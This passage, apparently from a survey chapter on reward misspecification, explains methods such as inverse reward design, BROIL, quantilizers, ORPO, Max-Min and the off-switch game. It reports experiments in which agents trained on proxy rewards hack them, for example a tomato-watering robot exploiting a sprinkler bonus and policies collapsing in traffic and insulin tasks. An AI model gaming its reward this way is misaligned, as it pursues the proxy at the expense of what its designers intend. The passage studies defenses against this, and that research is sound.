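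The training map contains no lava, however, so no reward the designer could have written would have led the robot across it. A penalty for lava therefore changes neither exp(β × w · φ̃) nor Z(w), and two candidate rewards that differ only in this penalty keep the same relative odds they had before the designer wrote anything. So a written weight of zero for lava is not evidence that lava is harmless.

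The same reasoning applies to features that happen to agree during training. If two sensors always identify terrain correctly in training, a reward based on either one produces the same behaviour there, so the robot has no reason to favour the one the designer happened to use.

Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a separate planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. The researchers tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of those rewards. The second borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

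### Planning for the worst sample

Inference alone doesn't make the robot careful, because averaging would again give it one fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights from the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule produces, and had the robot plan for the worst of them. They tried two versions:

- whole trajectory: maximize the minimum over w of the sum over steps of w · φ(s)
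- each step: maximize the sum over steps of the minimum over w of w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of the state s. The per-step version is more conservative because the worst weights can differ from one step to the next.

Taking the worst case at each step was also substantially more robust in the researchers' preliminary tests, probably because the sample was finite. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar, and the robot has sampled only two sets of reward weights. One scores lava at +8 and ice at −10, and the other scores lava at −10 and ice at +8. The whole route scores −2 under both sets, but adding up the worst score for each cell gives −20. If a detour scores −5, the whole-trajectory planner crosses and the per-step planner takes the detour. The whole-trajectory planner can detect the danger only if a single sample scores both terrains badly,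 whereas the per-step planner can take the low score for each terrain from a different sample.

The per-step version gives each state a fixed score, the lowest in the sample, and these scores form an ordinary reward function. The agent therefore behaves as if it were certain of its reward and strongly disliked unfamiliar terrain. This bears on the dispute with Armstrong, who could get much the same behaviour by raising the lava penalty in an average. The whole-trajectory version does not generally reduce to a single reward function of this kind. Both versions also depend on where each candidate reward has its zero, which makes no difference to an average.

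### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves up, down, left or right towards a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two simple versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. One version tested for side effects by adding lava, which the written reward left out. The other simulated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that gave matching readings during training but not on lava. One sensor read lava as grass, and the other read it as target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. When the sensor readings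 differed, these robots headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

The harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. No number stood for lava. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. Inverse reward design did about as well as it had with the indicators. Many sets of weights on the 50 numbers fit the familiar terrains equally well, and some give lava a low score.

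In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output. Every method did much worse. A map has many cells, so there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as a target, and this attracted the literal robot. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference used the classifier's output, which had lost much of the evidence that lava was unlike anything in training.

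These results come from small grids on which lava was rare and usually easy to avoid. The method assumes that some linear combination of the features is close to the true reward, and that the designer's mistakes are independent rather than systematically biased. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighting of them would come close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would go around an unexpected pot of gold.

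A later method limits the pessimism to terrain whose reward is uncertain. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, infer a distribution over the weight of each terrain from a few human demonstrations. If the distribution is nearly flat, the robot uses the lowest possible weight for that terrain, and otherwise it uses the average. This gives the robot a single reward function before it sets out, whereas in inverse reward design it has to compare several while driving. In a 3-D simulation of a village with grass, asphalt and mud, the robot completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios. In all three, it spent a smaller share of its time there than robots trained by related methods.

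### Between the average and the worst case

Planning for the worst sample has an awkward property. The more rewards the robot draws, the more extreme the worst one tends to be, so the size of the sample partly decides how cautious the robot is. CVaR avoids this, because the average over, say, the worst 5 percent settles down as the sample grows. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the ordinary average. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximizes

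λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return),

where both terms range over rewards drawn from the posterior. With λ = 1 the agent simply averages, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

Brown and colleagues object that pure worst-case planning makes an agent absurdly cautious. A vacuuming robot would avoid an unfamiliar pattern on the floor in case it was lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy highway. A faulty proxy reward caused the same failure to merge in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

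In the delivery robot example, CVaR over the worst 10 percent is the same as the worst case. The shortcut has an average of 7 and a CVaR of −20, the path has 5.3 and −1, and staying put has zero for both. A weight λ of about 0.16 on the average is enough to make the robot take the path instead of staying put. Above about 0.92, it takes the shortcut.

For agents with a limited number of states and actions, this problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The return under each reward is linear in the expected number of visits to each state, and CVaR adds only linear constraints. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

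The first example is a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but may be very expensive, increasingly so as the machine ages. Given 2,000 sampled cost functions, the averaging agent never replaced parts. The agent with λ = 0, which used CVaR over the worst 1 percent, always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before it. It acted at random in those two stages because, as with the coin toss for urn B, a mixture can have a better worst case than either action alone. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return and greatly improved the tail.

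The second example compares BROIL with two existing ways of learning from demonstrations. A grid has white and red cells of unknown reward and an exit in one corner. A single demonstration suggests that white is better than red, but doesn't cover the part of the grid where the short way out crosses red cells. The policy from LPAL, a maximin method, avoided red entirely, but it wandered and was sometimes slow to leave because LPAL was also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour. The policy from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method, also wandered and sometimes crossed red cells. BROIL's policy took more direct routes and had better returns than both, on average and in the worst 5 percent of cases.

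That comparison favours BROIL in two ways. Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimized against, so its success shows that the optimization works, but not that BROIL would do well under the true reward. And LPAL did poorly partly because it matches the demonstrator, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a minimum with CVaR.

BROIL can also measure each policy against the demonstrator, by subtracting the demonstrator's return under the same reward, and this changes which risks the policy avoids. With λ = 0, the version that used plain returns took a shortcut through one red cell, because some sampled rewards penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, giving a long path across white cells a low return. The version that used returns relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells entirely. The demonstrator had visited only white cells,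 so the agent could fall furthest behind under rewards that penalized red cells heavily.

### Scaling up to continuous tasks

A linear program can't handle a robot arm, whose positions and movements vary continuously and whose dynamics the agent has to learn. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts the objective to policy-gradient training, which improves a policy by making actions more likely when they led to good results. The algorithm, PG-BROIL, scores each batch of runs under every sampled reward, then gives more weight in the next update to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. With λ = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst 5 percent, a reward in the tail gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.5, compared with 0.5 for the others. The extra scoring takes computing time but no additional runs.

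In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and could save time by crossing a grey area. Crossing was worth +5 on average but carried a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 500. The robot went straight through with high values of λ and took a longer way around with low values. Training only on the worst cases was unstable, so a policy trained with λ = 0.2 did at least as well as one trained with λ = 0 on both the average and CVaR, and better on at least one of them.

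Javed and colleagues then used rewards inferred from a few human comparisons between demonstrations. Their clearest contrast is with Bayesian REX, which infers the same posterior over rewards but trains the agent on the average reward under it. A third method trains on the single reward that best fits the human comparisons. In the TrashBot task, a robot should pick up litter and stay out of a grey border. In the Reacher task, an arm should reach a target without passing through a region that no demonstration had entered.

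| Average per test episode | Single best-fitting reward | Average reward (Bayesian REX) | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher: steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In the Reacher task, the sampled weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1, with a slightly favourable average. As the theory predicts, the averaging agent often entered the region and the cautious agent stayed out. The cautious agent still spent about as long at the target, so avoiding the region did little harm to its performance.

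The TrashBot result is more surprising, because the cautious robot collected five times as much litter as the averaging one. In the demonstrations, good behaviour coincided with being in the white area between the borders, so the average reward gave about as much for being there as for picking up litter. Some of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that hedged could not rely on sitting in it and had to collect litter. Here hedging reduced reward hacking without making the agent passive. However, an agent that fully maximized the average reward should also have collected litter, since each piece added to its score. Part of the gap probably arose because training easily led the averaging robot to stay in the white area for the points available there.

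PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in the video game Boxing, where the score is hits landed minus hits taken. Five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. Javed and colleagues used a different λ in each task (0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing). For TrashBot and Boxing, they reported the value that had worked best, which a designer could not identify without access to the true score.

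### One formula for pessimistic scores

In RLHF, the sampled rewards are usually an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Developers can combine the models' scores for an answer by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all three from one formula.

They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores, p, with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay for the change. The price is β times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's pessimistic score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

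minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β × log(average of exp(−r / β) under p).

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution, and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the score approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β) exactly, which is the variance-penalized rule. The person choosing between urns treated all probabilities within her range alike and ignored those outside it, whereas this formula allows every distribution over the ensemble's scores but penalizes the more extreme ones more heavily.

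Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an answer that eight of ten reward models rate highly and two rate poorly. If the high scores are 5 and the low scores are 0, the mean and variance are both 4 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

At β = 2, the adversary raises the share of the two low-scoring models from 20 percent to about 75 percent. The variance rule is a good approximation only when β is large. At β = 0.25 it gives −4, which no reweighting of the ensemble could produce, because no model scored the answer below 0.

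Now suppose all ten models give a second answer a score of 3. The disputed answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3, but the undisputed one has the higher minimum. The exact formula ranks the undisputed answer higher when β is below about 2.6, and the variance rule does so when β is below 2. Between those values, the two pessimistic rules would train a language model to prefer different answers.

Uncertainty lowers the score only because the formula assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, in which the probability that an answer counts as optimal grows exponentially with its reward. Averaging that probability over the ensemble gives the same formula with both minus signs changed to plus. The disputed answer then scores 4.59 at β = 2, above its mean. Uncertainty about a reward can therefore make an agent bolder if it treats the errors as chance, or more careful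 if it expects its own search to exploit them. Gao and colleagues' over-optimization curves are a reason to expect exploitation in RLHF.

The paper contains no training experiments, but its derivation suggests when each rule should work. Taking the minimum score suits a reward model that could be wrong in almost any way, although it discards every other score. The variance penalty suits scores that are roughly normal. It needs a good estimate of the variance, and with five reward models the typical error in that estimate is about 71 percent of the variance. The variance also has to reflect how wrong the models are likely to be, which it may not do if training has made them overconfident. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR for heavy-tailed distributions.

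They set β, which limits how far the adversary can distort the scores, equal to the strength of RLHF's existing divergence penalty, which limits how far the language model moves from its reference policy. The two settings need not match. Because they are tied, a developer who loosens the penalty, letting the model explore answers further from the reference, automatically makes the scoring more pessimistic.

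## The view that an agent should stay near behaviour already known to be acceptable

Averaging and worst-case planning both require some idea of what the true reward might be. A designer without one may still know that some existing behaviour, such as that of human drivers or an earlier language model, does little harm, because people have observed it for a long time. She can then let the agent pursue the proxy reward only while it stays close to that behaviour. The divergence penalty in RLHF works this way, and researchers have since worked out which errors in the reward it protects against.

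### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that maximizes its stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. Human traders hardly ever crash the market, so a program that copied their trades would hardly ever do so either, but it would also earn no more than they do.

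A quantilizer starts from a reference policy π₀, such as the habits of human traders. It ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's choices. It then picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy. When q is 100 percent, it imitates the reference policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it tends towards choosing the action with the highest proxy reward that the reference policy ever takes.

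Keeping only the top fraction q raises the probability of each remaining action from π₀(a) to π₀(a)/q and lowers all the others to zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, provided it is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a and Σ adds over all actions. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million choices and q is 1 percent, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster would be. The bound holds even if every disastrous action is among the top 1 percent by proxy reward.

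No rule that keeps every possible expected cost within 1/q times its level under the base policy π₀ earns more proxy reward on average than a quantilizer. A cost might fall on one action alone, so any such rule must give each action a probability of at most π₀(a)/q. Within those limits, an agent maximizes expected proxy reward as a quantilizer does, by giving actions their maximum probability in order of proxy reward, highest first, until the probabilities sum to 1.

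A smaller q raises the average proxy score but allows a larger average overestimate. Suppose that proxy scores under the reference policy are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and overestimate the true value by 1 point on average. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, and its average overestimate can be as high as 1/q, so the quantilizer's average true value is at least 100 − 50q − 1/q. This bound is 49 for pure imitation (q = 1), about 86 when q is 14 percent, and −0.5 when q is 1 percent. Choosing q to maximize this bound means planning for the worst case, in which an adversary can place the overestimates on any actions but cannot raise their average under the reference policy.

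The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule to each action separately. With q at 10 percent, a sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, because each choice can multiply its probability by 10. Applying the rule once to whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must be able to draw whole plans from the reference policy.

The bound also gives little reassurance if the reference policy often does harm that the proxy ignores, since the quantilizer may do that harm even more often. Ryan Carey (2019) argues in *When to use quantilization* that this combination should be rare, because a teacher writing a reward may forget some possible failures but ought not to leave out the mistakes she often makes herself.

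### The adversary behind a divergence penalty

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on each action's probability. A divergence penalty has no such limit and instead charges the agent for departing from the reference policy. For a single choice, the KL penalty is

β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where β sets its strength, as in the RLHF objective.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved that training with any convex penalty is equivalent to a game against an adversary who changes the reward. The adversary tries to make the highest attainable return as low as possible while also trying to keep the changed reward close to the original. The policy that is best with the penalty is also a best policy for the adversary's chosen reward without the penalty. The result also covers entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for varying its actions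 and which developers usually add to encourage exploration.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes the adversary can make. Under a KL penalty, an adversary who subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action must satisfy

Σ π₀(a) × exp(Δ(a) / β) ≤ 1.

For a single choice, a short calculation shows why this limit matches the penalty. The agent's expected loss from the changes is Σ π(a) × Δ(a). Subtracting the penalty from that loss gives

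Σ π(a) × Δ(a) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × Σ π(a) × log[π₀(a) × exp(Δ(a) / β) / π(a)]
≤ β × log[Σ π₀(a) × exp(Δ(a) / β)] ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second follows from the limit on the adversary. So the adversary can take away at most β × KL. It takes exactly that much by choosing Δ(a) = β × log(π(a) / π₀(a)), which satisfies the limit because the sum becomes Σ π(a) = 1. A policy's worst-case reward is therefore its expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy that maximizes the penalized reward also maximizes the worst-case reward.

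Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy picks each half the time and β is 1, the best policy under the penalty picks the first action 57 percent of the time. The adversary's best reply lowers the first action's reward by 0.14 and raises the second's by 0.16. Both are then worth 0.96, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Its average reward is at least 0.96 under any reward the adversary could have chosen, whereas an agent that always picked the first action would be guaranteed only 0.41.

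The same researchers trained an agent in a grid world that gave it 5 for collecting a pill and took away 1 for stepping in water. The reference policy picked all four directions equally often. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With a strong penalty, the agent hedged against this by sometimes heading for the water, but with a weak penalty it hardly hedged.

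The duality makes staying near a reference policy a kind of worst-case planning, but the choice of penalty determines the set of rewards it plans for. That set need not reflect the mistakes a designer is likely to make. Under a KL penalty, the adversary cannot lower one action's reward without raising another's, and it can lower the reward of action a by at most β × log(1 / π₀(a)). With β at 1, that limit is just under 14 for an action that the reference policy takes once in a million times. If the proxy overvalues such an action by 100, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee does not apply.

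### Proxies that track the goal in ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how designers choose a proxy. They argue that a designer pictures typical behaviour and writes a reward that tracks her goal for that behaviour, as average speed does in ordinary traffic. Their definition of a proxy therefore requires a correlation like the one Pan and colleagues measured.

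The definition uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over the reference policy's occupancy measure is r, where r is greater than zero. If the reference policy is a human driver, it rarely stops permanently on a highway ramp, so the proxy and the true reward can differ greatly for that behaviour and still correlate well.

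Earlier definitions ruled out most realistic proxies. Under one, a proxy was unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward. Another applied only if the proxy and true reward never differed by more than a fixed amount, but in many real cases they differ hugely in a few states. A learned reward can also meet the new definition. If a reward model accurately predicts people's judgements of answers like those in its training data, its scores will correlate with the true reward on such answers.

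Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is stricter than the ordinary use of the term, because an agent that exploits the proxy but still slightly outperforms the reference policy does not count. The proxy must also correlate positively with the true reward. This excludes cases such as training an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed, where the agent would behave terribly but nobody could have thought the reward a reasonable proxy.

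The researchers checked the definition on five simulated tasks. Traffic control, epidemic policy and insulin dosing come from Pan and colleagues. The insulin task reverses the original rewards, with the patient's health now the true reward and cost the proxy. In the fourth task, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The fifth is RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy, but training on the proxy alone drove the true reward far below the reference policy's.

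### Penalizing unfamiliar states

The correlation leads to a guarantee. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To calculate it, take the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's for each state and action, average the ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. In a single choice, a quantilizer's divergence is 1/q − 1, or 99 when q is 1 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

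(1/r) × [g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²],

provided that the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains the agent to maximize the expression in brackets. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions of the learned and reference policies, while ORPO also compares the states they reach. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every reading and let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, even though its actions look almost the same. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ once a model holds long conversations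 or uses tools, because each action then affects the situations it meets later.

The chi-squared divergence also grows much faster than KL for unusual behaviour. If the new policy gives an answer a thousand times as often as the reference policy does, that answer counts as about 7 in the average used to compute KL, but about 1,000 in the one used to compute chi-squared.

An agent in a large environment cannot compute these ratios directly, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates each ratio. ORPO subtracts a corresponding penalty from the proxy reward, updates the policy on the result, and updates the discriminator again.

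The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. For RLHF, the fourth column shows a chi-squared penalty on answers, because including states makes no difference there.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
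| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The KL penalty on actions barely changed the epidemic and insulin policies from where they started, while ORPO improved on the reference policy in every task. In traffic and insulin, ORPO achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved only about 11 percent, so the agent missed a far better policy by staying close to the reference. The tomato robot did better when trained with ORPO than when trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

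These figures make all the penalties look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. They did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model because they had found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization.

### Planning for every correlated reward

ORPO still optimises one fixed proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent for the worst case among all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. This set is infinite, but they derive an exact formula for its worst case, so their method, Max-Min, does not need to sample candidate rewards.

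One can derive the formula with Pythagoras' theorem. Scale every reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then splits into a part of size r that follows the proxy and a part of size √(1 − r²) that has no correlation with it. The change in the agent's behaviour splits in the same way. Its total squared size is χ², and the part that follows the proxy has squared size g², because that part produces the whole proxy gain. This leaves χ² − g² for changes that contribute nothing to the proxy. The adversary does the most damage by pointing the uncorrelated part of the reward directly against these leftover changes. The agent's gain in true reward is therefore at least

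r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Suppose that r is 0.6 and the proxy gain g is 1. A policy with a χ² of 1.25 has a guaranteed gain of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. For a policy with a χ² of 2, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. This second policy may well be better than the reference policy under the true reward, but the designer has no assurance that it is. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when χ² reaches about 1.56.

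The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the true reward must belong to the set, so its correlation with the proxy must be r. The guarantee still holds if the correlation is higher and the proxy gain is positive, but it can fail if the correlation is lower. Second, the agent must not do anything that the reference policy never does. The correlation gives no information about such behaviour, so the adversary could assign it an arbitrarily low reward. For example, if a robot's reference policy never crosses lava, the guarantee no longer applies once the robot steps onto lava.

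Max-Min's formula and ORPO's guarantee improvement for the same policies, because both are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − r²) × χ². Max-Min's figure is never lower than ORPO's, because it is the exact worst case. In the first example above, Max-Min's formula guarantees 0.2 and ORPO's guarantees 0.18. The methods differ more in what they train the agent to do, because Max-Min does not penalize the part of a change in behaviour that directly produces proxy gain.

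The condition is strict when the correlation is weak. At a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee holds until χ² is about five times g², but at 0.3 it holds only until χ² is about 10 percent larger than g². In a single choice, an agent can meet the condition at any positive correlation by multiplying each action's reference probability by 1 + g × (its scaled proxy score), as long as no factor is negative. Then χ² equals g² and the agent is guaranteed to gain r × g. A quantilizer gets less proxy gain for the same departure from the reference policy, because it treats all actions in the top fraction alike, whatever their proxy scores. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, no value of q guarantees it a gain under this formula unless the correlation exceeds about 0.60. In longer tasks, the environment restricts which occupancy measures an agent can produce, so even a good proxy may not allow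 a guaranteed improvement.

The set of all correlated rewards includes many that no designer would want. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, Linear Max-Min, in which the adversary can choose only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. Syed and Schapire put similar limits on the adversary in their driving experiments.

### Results on the five tasks

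Liu and colleagues tested Max-Min on the same five tasks. They suspected that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates to recognize unfamiliar states reliably, so they also retrained ORPO with the longer discriminator training that Max-Min uses. This raised training time in the insulin task from about 7 hours to 37. In RLHF, where the ratios need no discriminator, they instead added a comparison with an ensemble of five small reward models whose scores they averaged.

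The next table shows the true reward. The two teams' scores differ even for the reference policy, so only comparisons within a table are meaningful.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Retrained ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
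| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Max-Min improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, whereas ORPO fell below it in the epidemic task. But ORPO earned more true reward than Max-Min in traffic, tomatoes and RLHF. An agent that prepares for every correlated reward function gives up some true reward when the true function is far from the worst case. In the epidemic and insulin tasks, retraining ORPO's discriminator gave it nearly the same true reward as Max-Min, so most of the improvement there did not require the new objective. The ensemble scored 16.12 in RLHF, only slightly above the reference policy.

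The differences are much larger under the worst correlated reward. Here the reference policy always scores zero, and scores are measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy.

| Task | ORPO | Retrained ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
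| RLHF | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Max-Min loses far less than ORPO in most tasks, but its worst case is below zero in all five. So none of the trained policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, though nearly all of them did under the true reward. The comparison also favours Max-Min, because it uses the quantity Max-Min was trained to maximize, and the researchers chose r by the same measure.

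Stronger support for the method comes from a broader test on the traffic and epidemic tasks. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlation levels and scored the trained policies on all of them. Max-Min had the highest average score and the lowest variance across a wide range of levels. Few of these weightings would be as bad for a policy as the worst case, so the result suggests that Max-Min training also helps against ordinary mistakes in the weights.

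The worst-case figures exclude states and actions that the reference policy never visited, where the second condition fails. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time on these and retrained ORPO about 0.02 percent, while the discriminator detected none for Max-Min. In the tomato world, which is small enough to count them from sampled runs, Max-Min spent about 0.001 percent of its time on them and retrained ORPO about 0.003 percent. This difference would offset Max-Min's lower score in the table only if the reward for unvisited states and actions could fall below about −13,500.

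In the epidemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited behaviour for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare cases. A designer who relies on the guarantee in a large environment therefore has to trust a second learned network to detect when it no longer holds.

Linear Max-Min achieved worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task when the adversary could weight only the features in the proxy. However, each proxy omitted a feature of the true reward, which was commuting time in traffic and the political cost of lockdowns in the epidemic task. When the adversary could use the true reward's features instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guaranteed gains had depended on excluding the features the designer had left out.

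The adversary's choice of weights can also help a designer find such an omission. The worst reward for ORPO's epidemic policy put a heavy weight on political cost, which the proxy had ignored, while the worst reward for Max-Min's policy put no weight on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that designers use these weights to see where a proxy is vulnerable and then revise it. However, this method can find a missing feature only if someone has already put it on the list.

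## The view that the reward should be corrected rather than hedged

A robot that uses inverse reward design avoids an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem. A single question would let the robot collect the gold and still avoid the lava. On this view, an agent should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help and what to ask about.

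### The value of letting a person decide

An agent that averages over candidate rewards behaves as if it had one fixed reward, but only while it cannot learn more about the true one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can learn more, because a person's decision to switch it off is evidence about what she wants. The robot can carry out a plan at once, propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Its objective is to maximize U, the plan's value to her, which she knows but the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0, so a rational person stops the plan exactly when U is negative.

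Suppose the delivery robot plans to take the shortcut through the plants.

| Robot's choice | Weeds (0.9) | Prize flowers (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting gains 2 points because the owner stops the robot in just those cases where the shortcut would cost 20. The robot is maximizing a plain average, so it lets her decide without any aversion to risk. In general, the gain over the better of the other two choices is the smaller of

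- P(U > 0) × (average of U when it is positive)
- P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative),

which here are 9 and 2. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Decision theorists know the same result as the value of information: free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Waiting also does well under the cautious rules. It has the highest CVaR over the worst 20 percent (5, against 2.5 for the path around the bed), has zero regret under both rewards, and ties with staying put under maximin. The choice between averaging and hedging hardly matters when the agent can get a reliable answer without losing reward.

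In practice, getting an answer from the owner takes time and effort, and the answer is sometimes wrong. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction ε of the time, waiting is worth 9 − 11ε, which falls below 7 once ε exceeds about 18 percent. Even a perfect answer is not worth waiting for if the delay loses more than 2 points, and an answer that arrives after the robot has crushed the flowers is worth nothing. Correcting the reward therefore requires accurate feedback that takes little time or effort to get and arrives before any irreversible harm.

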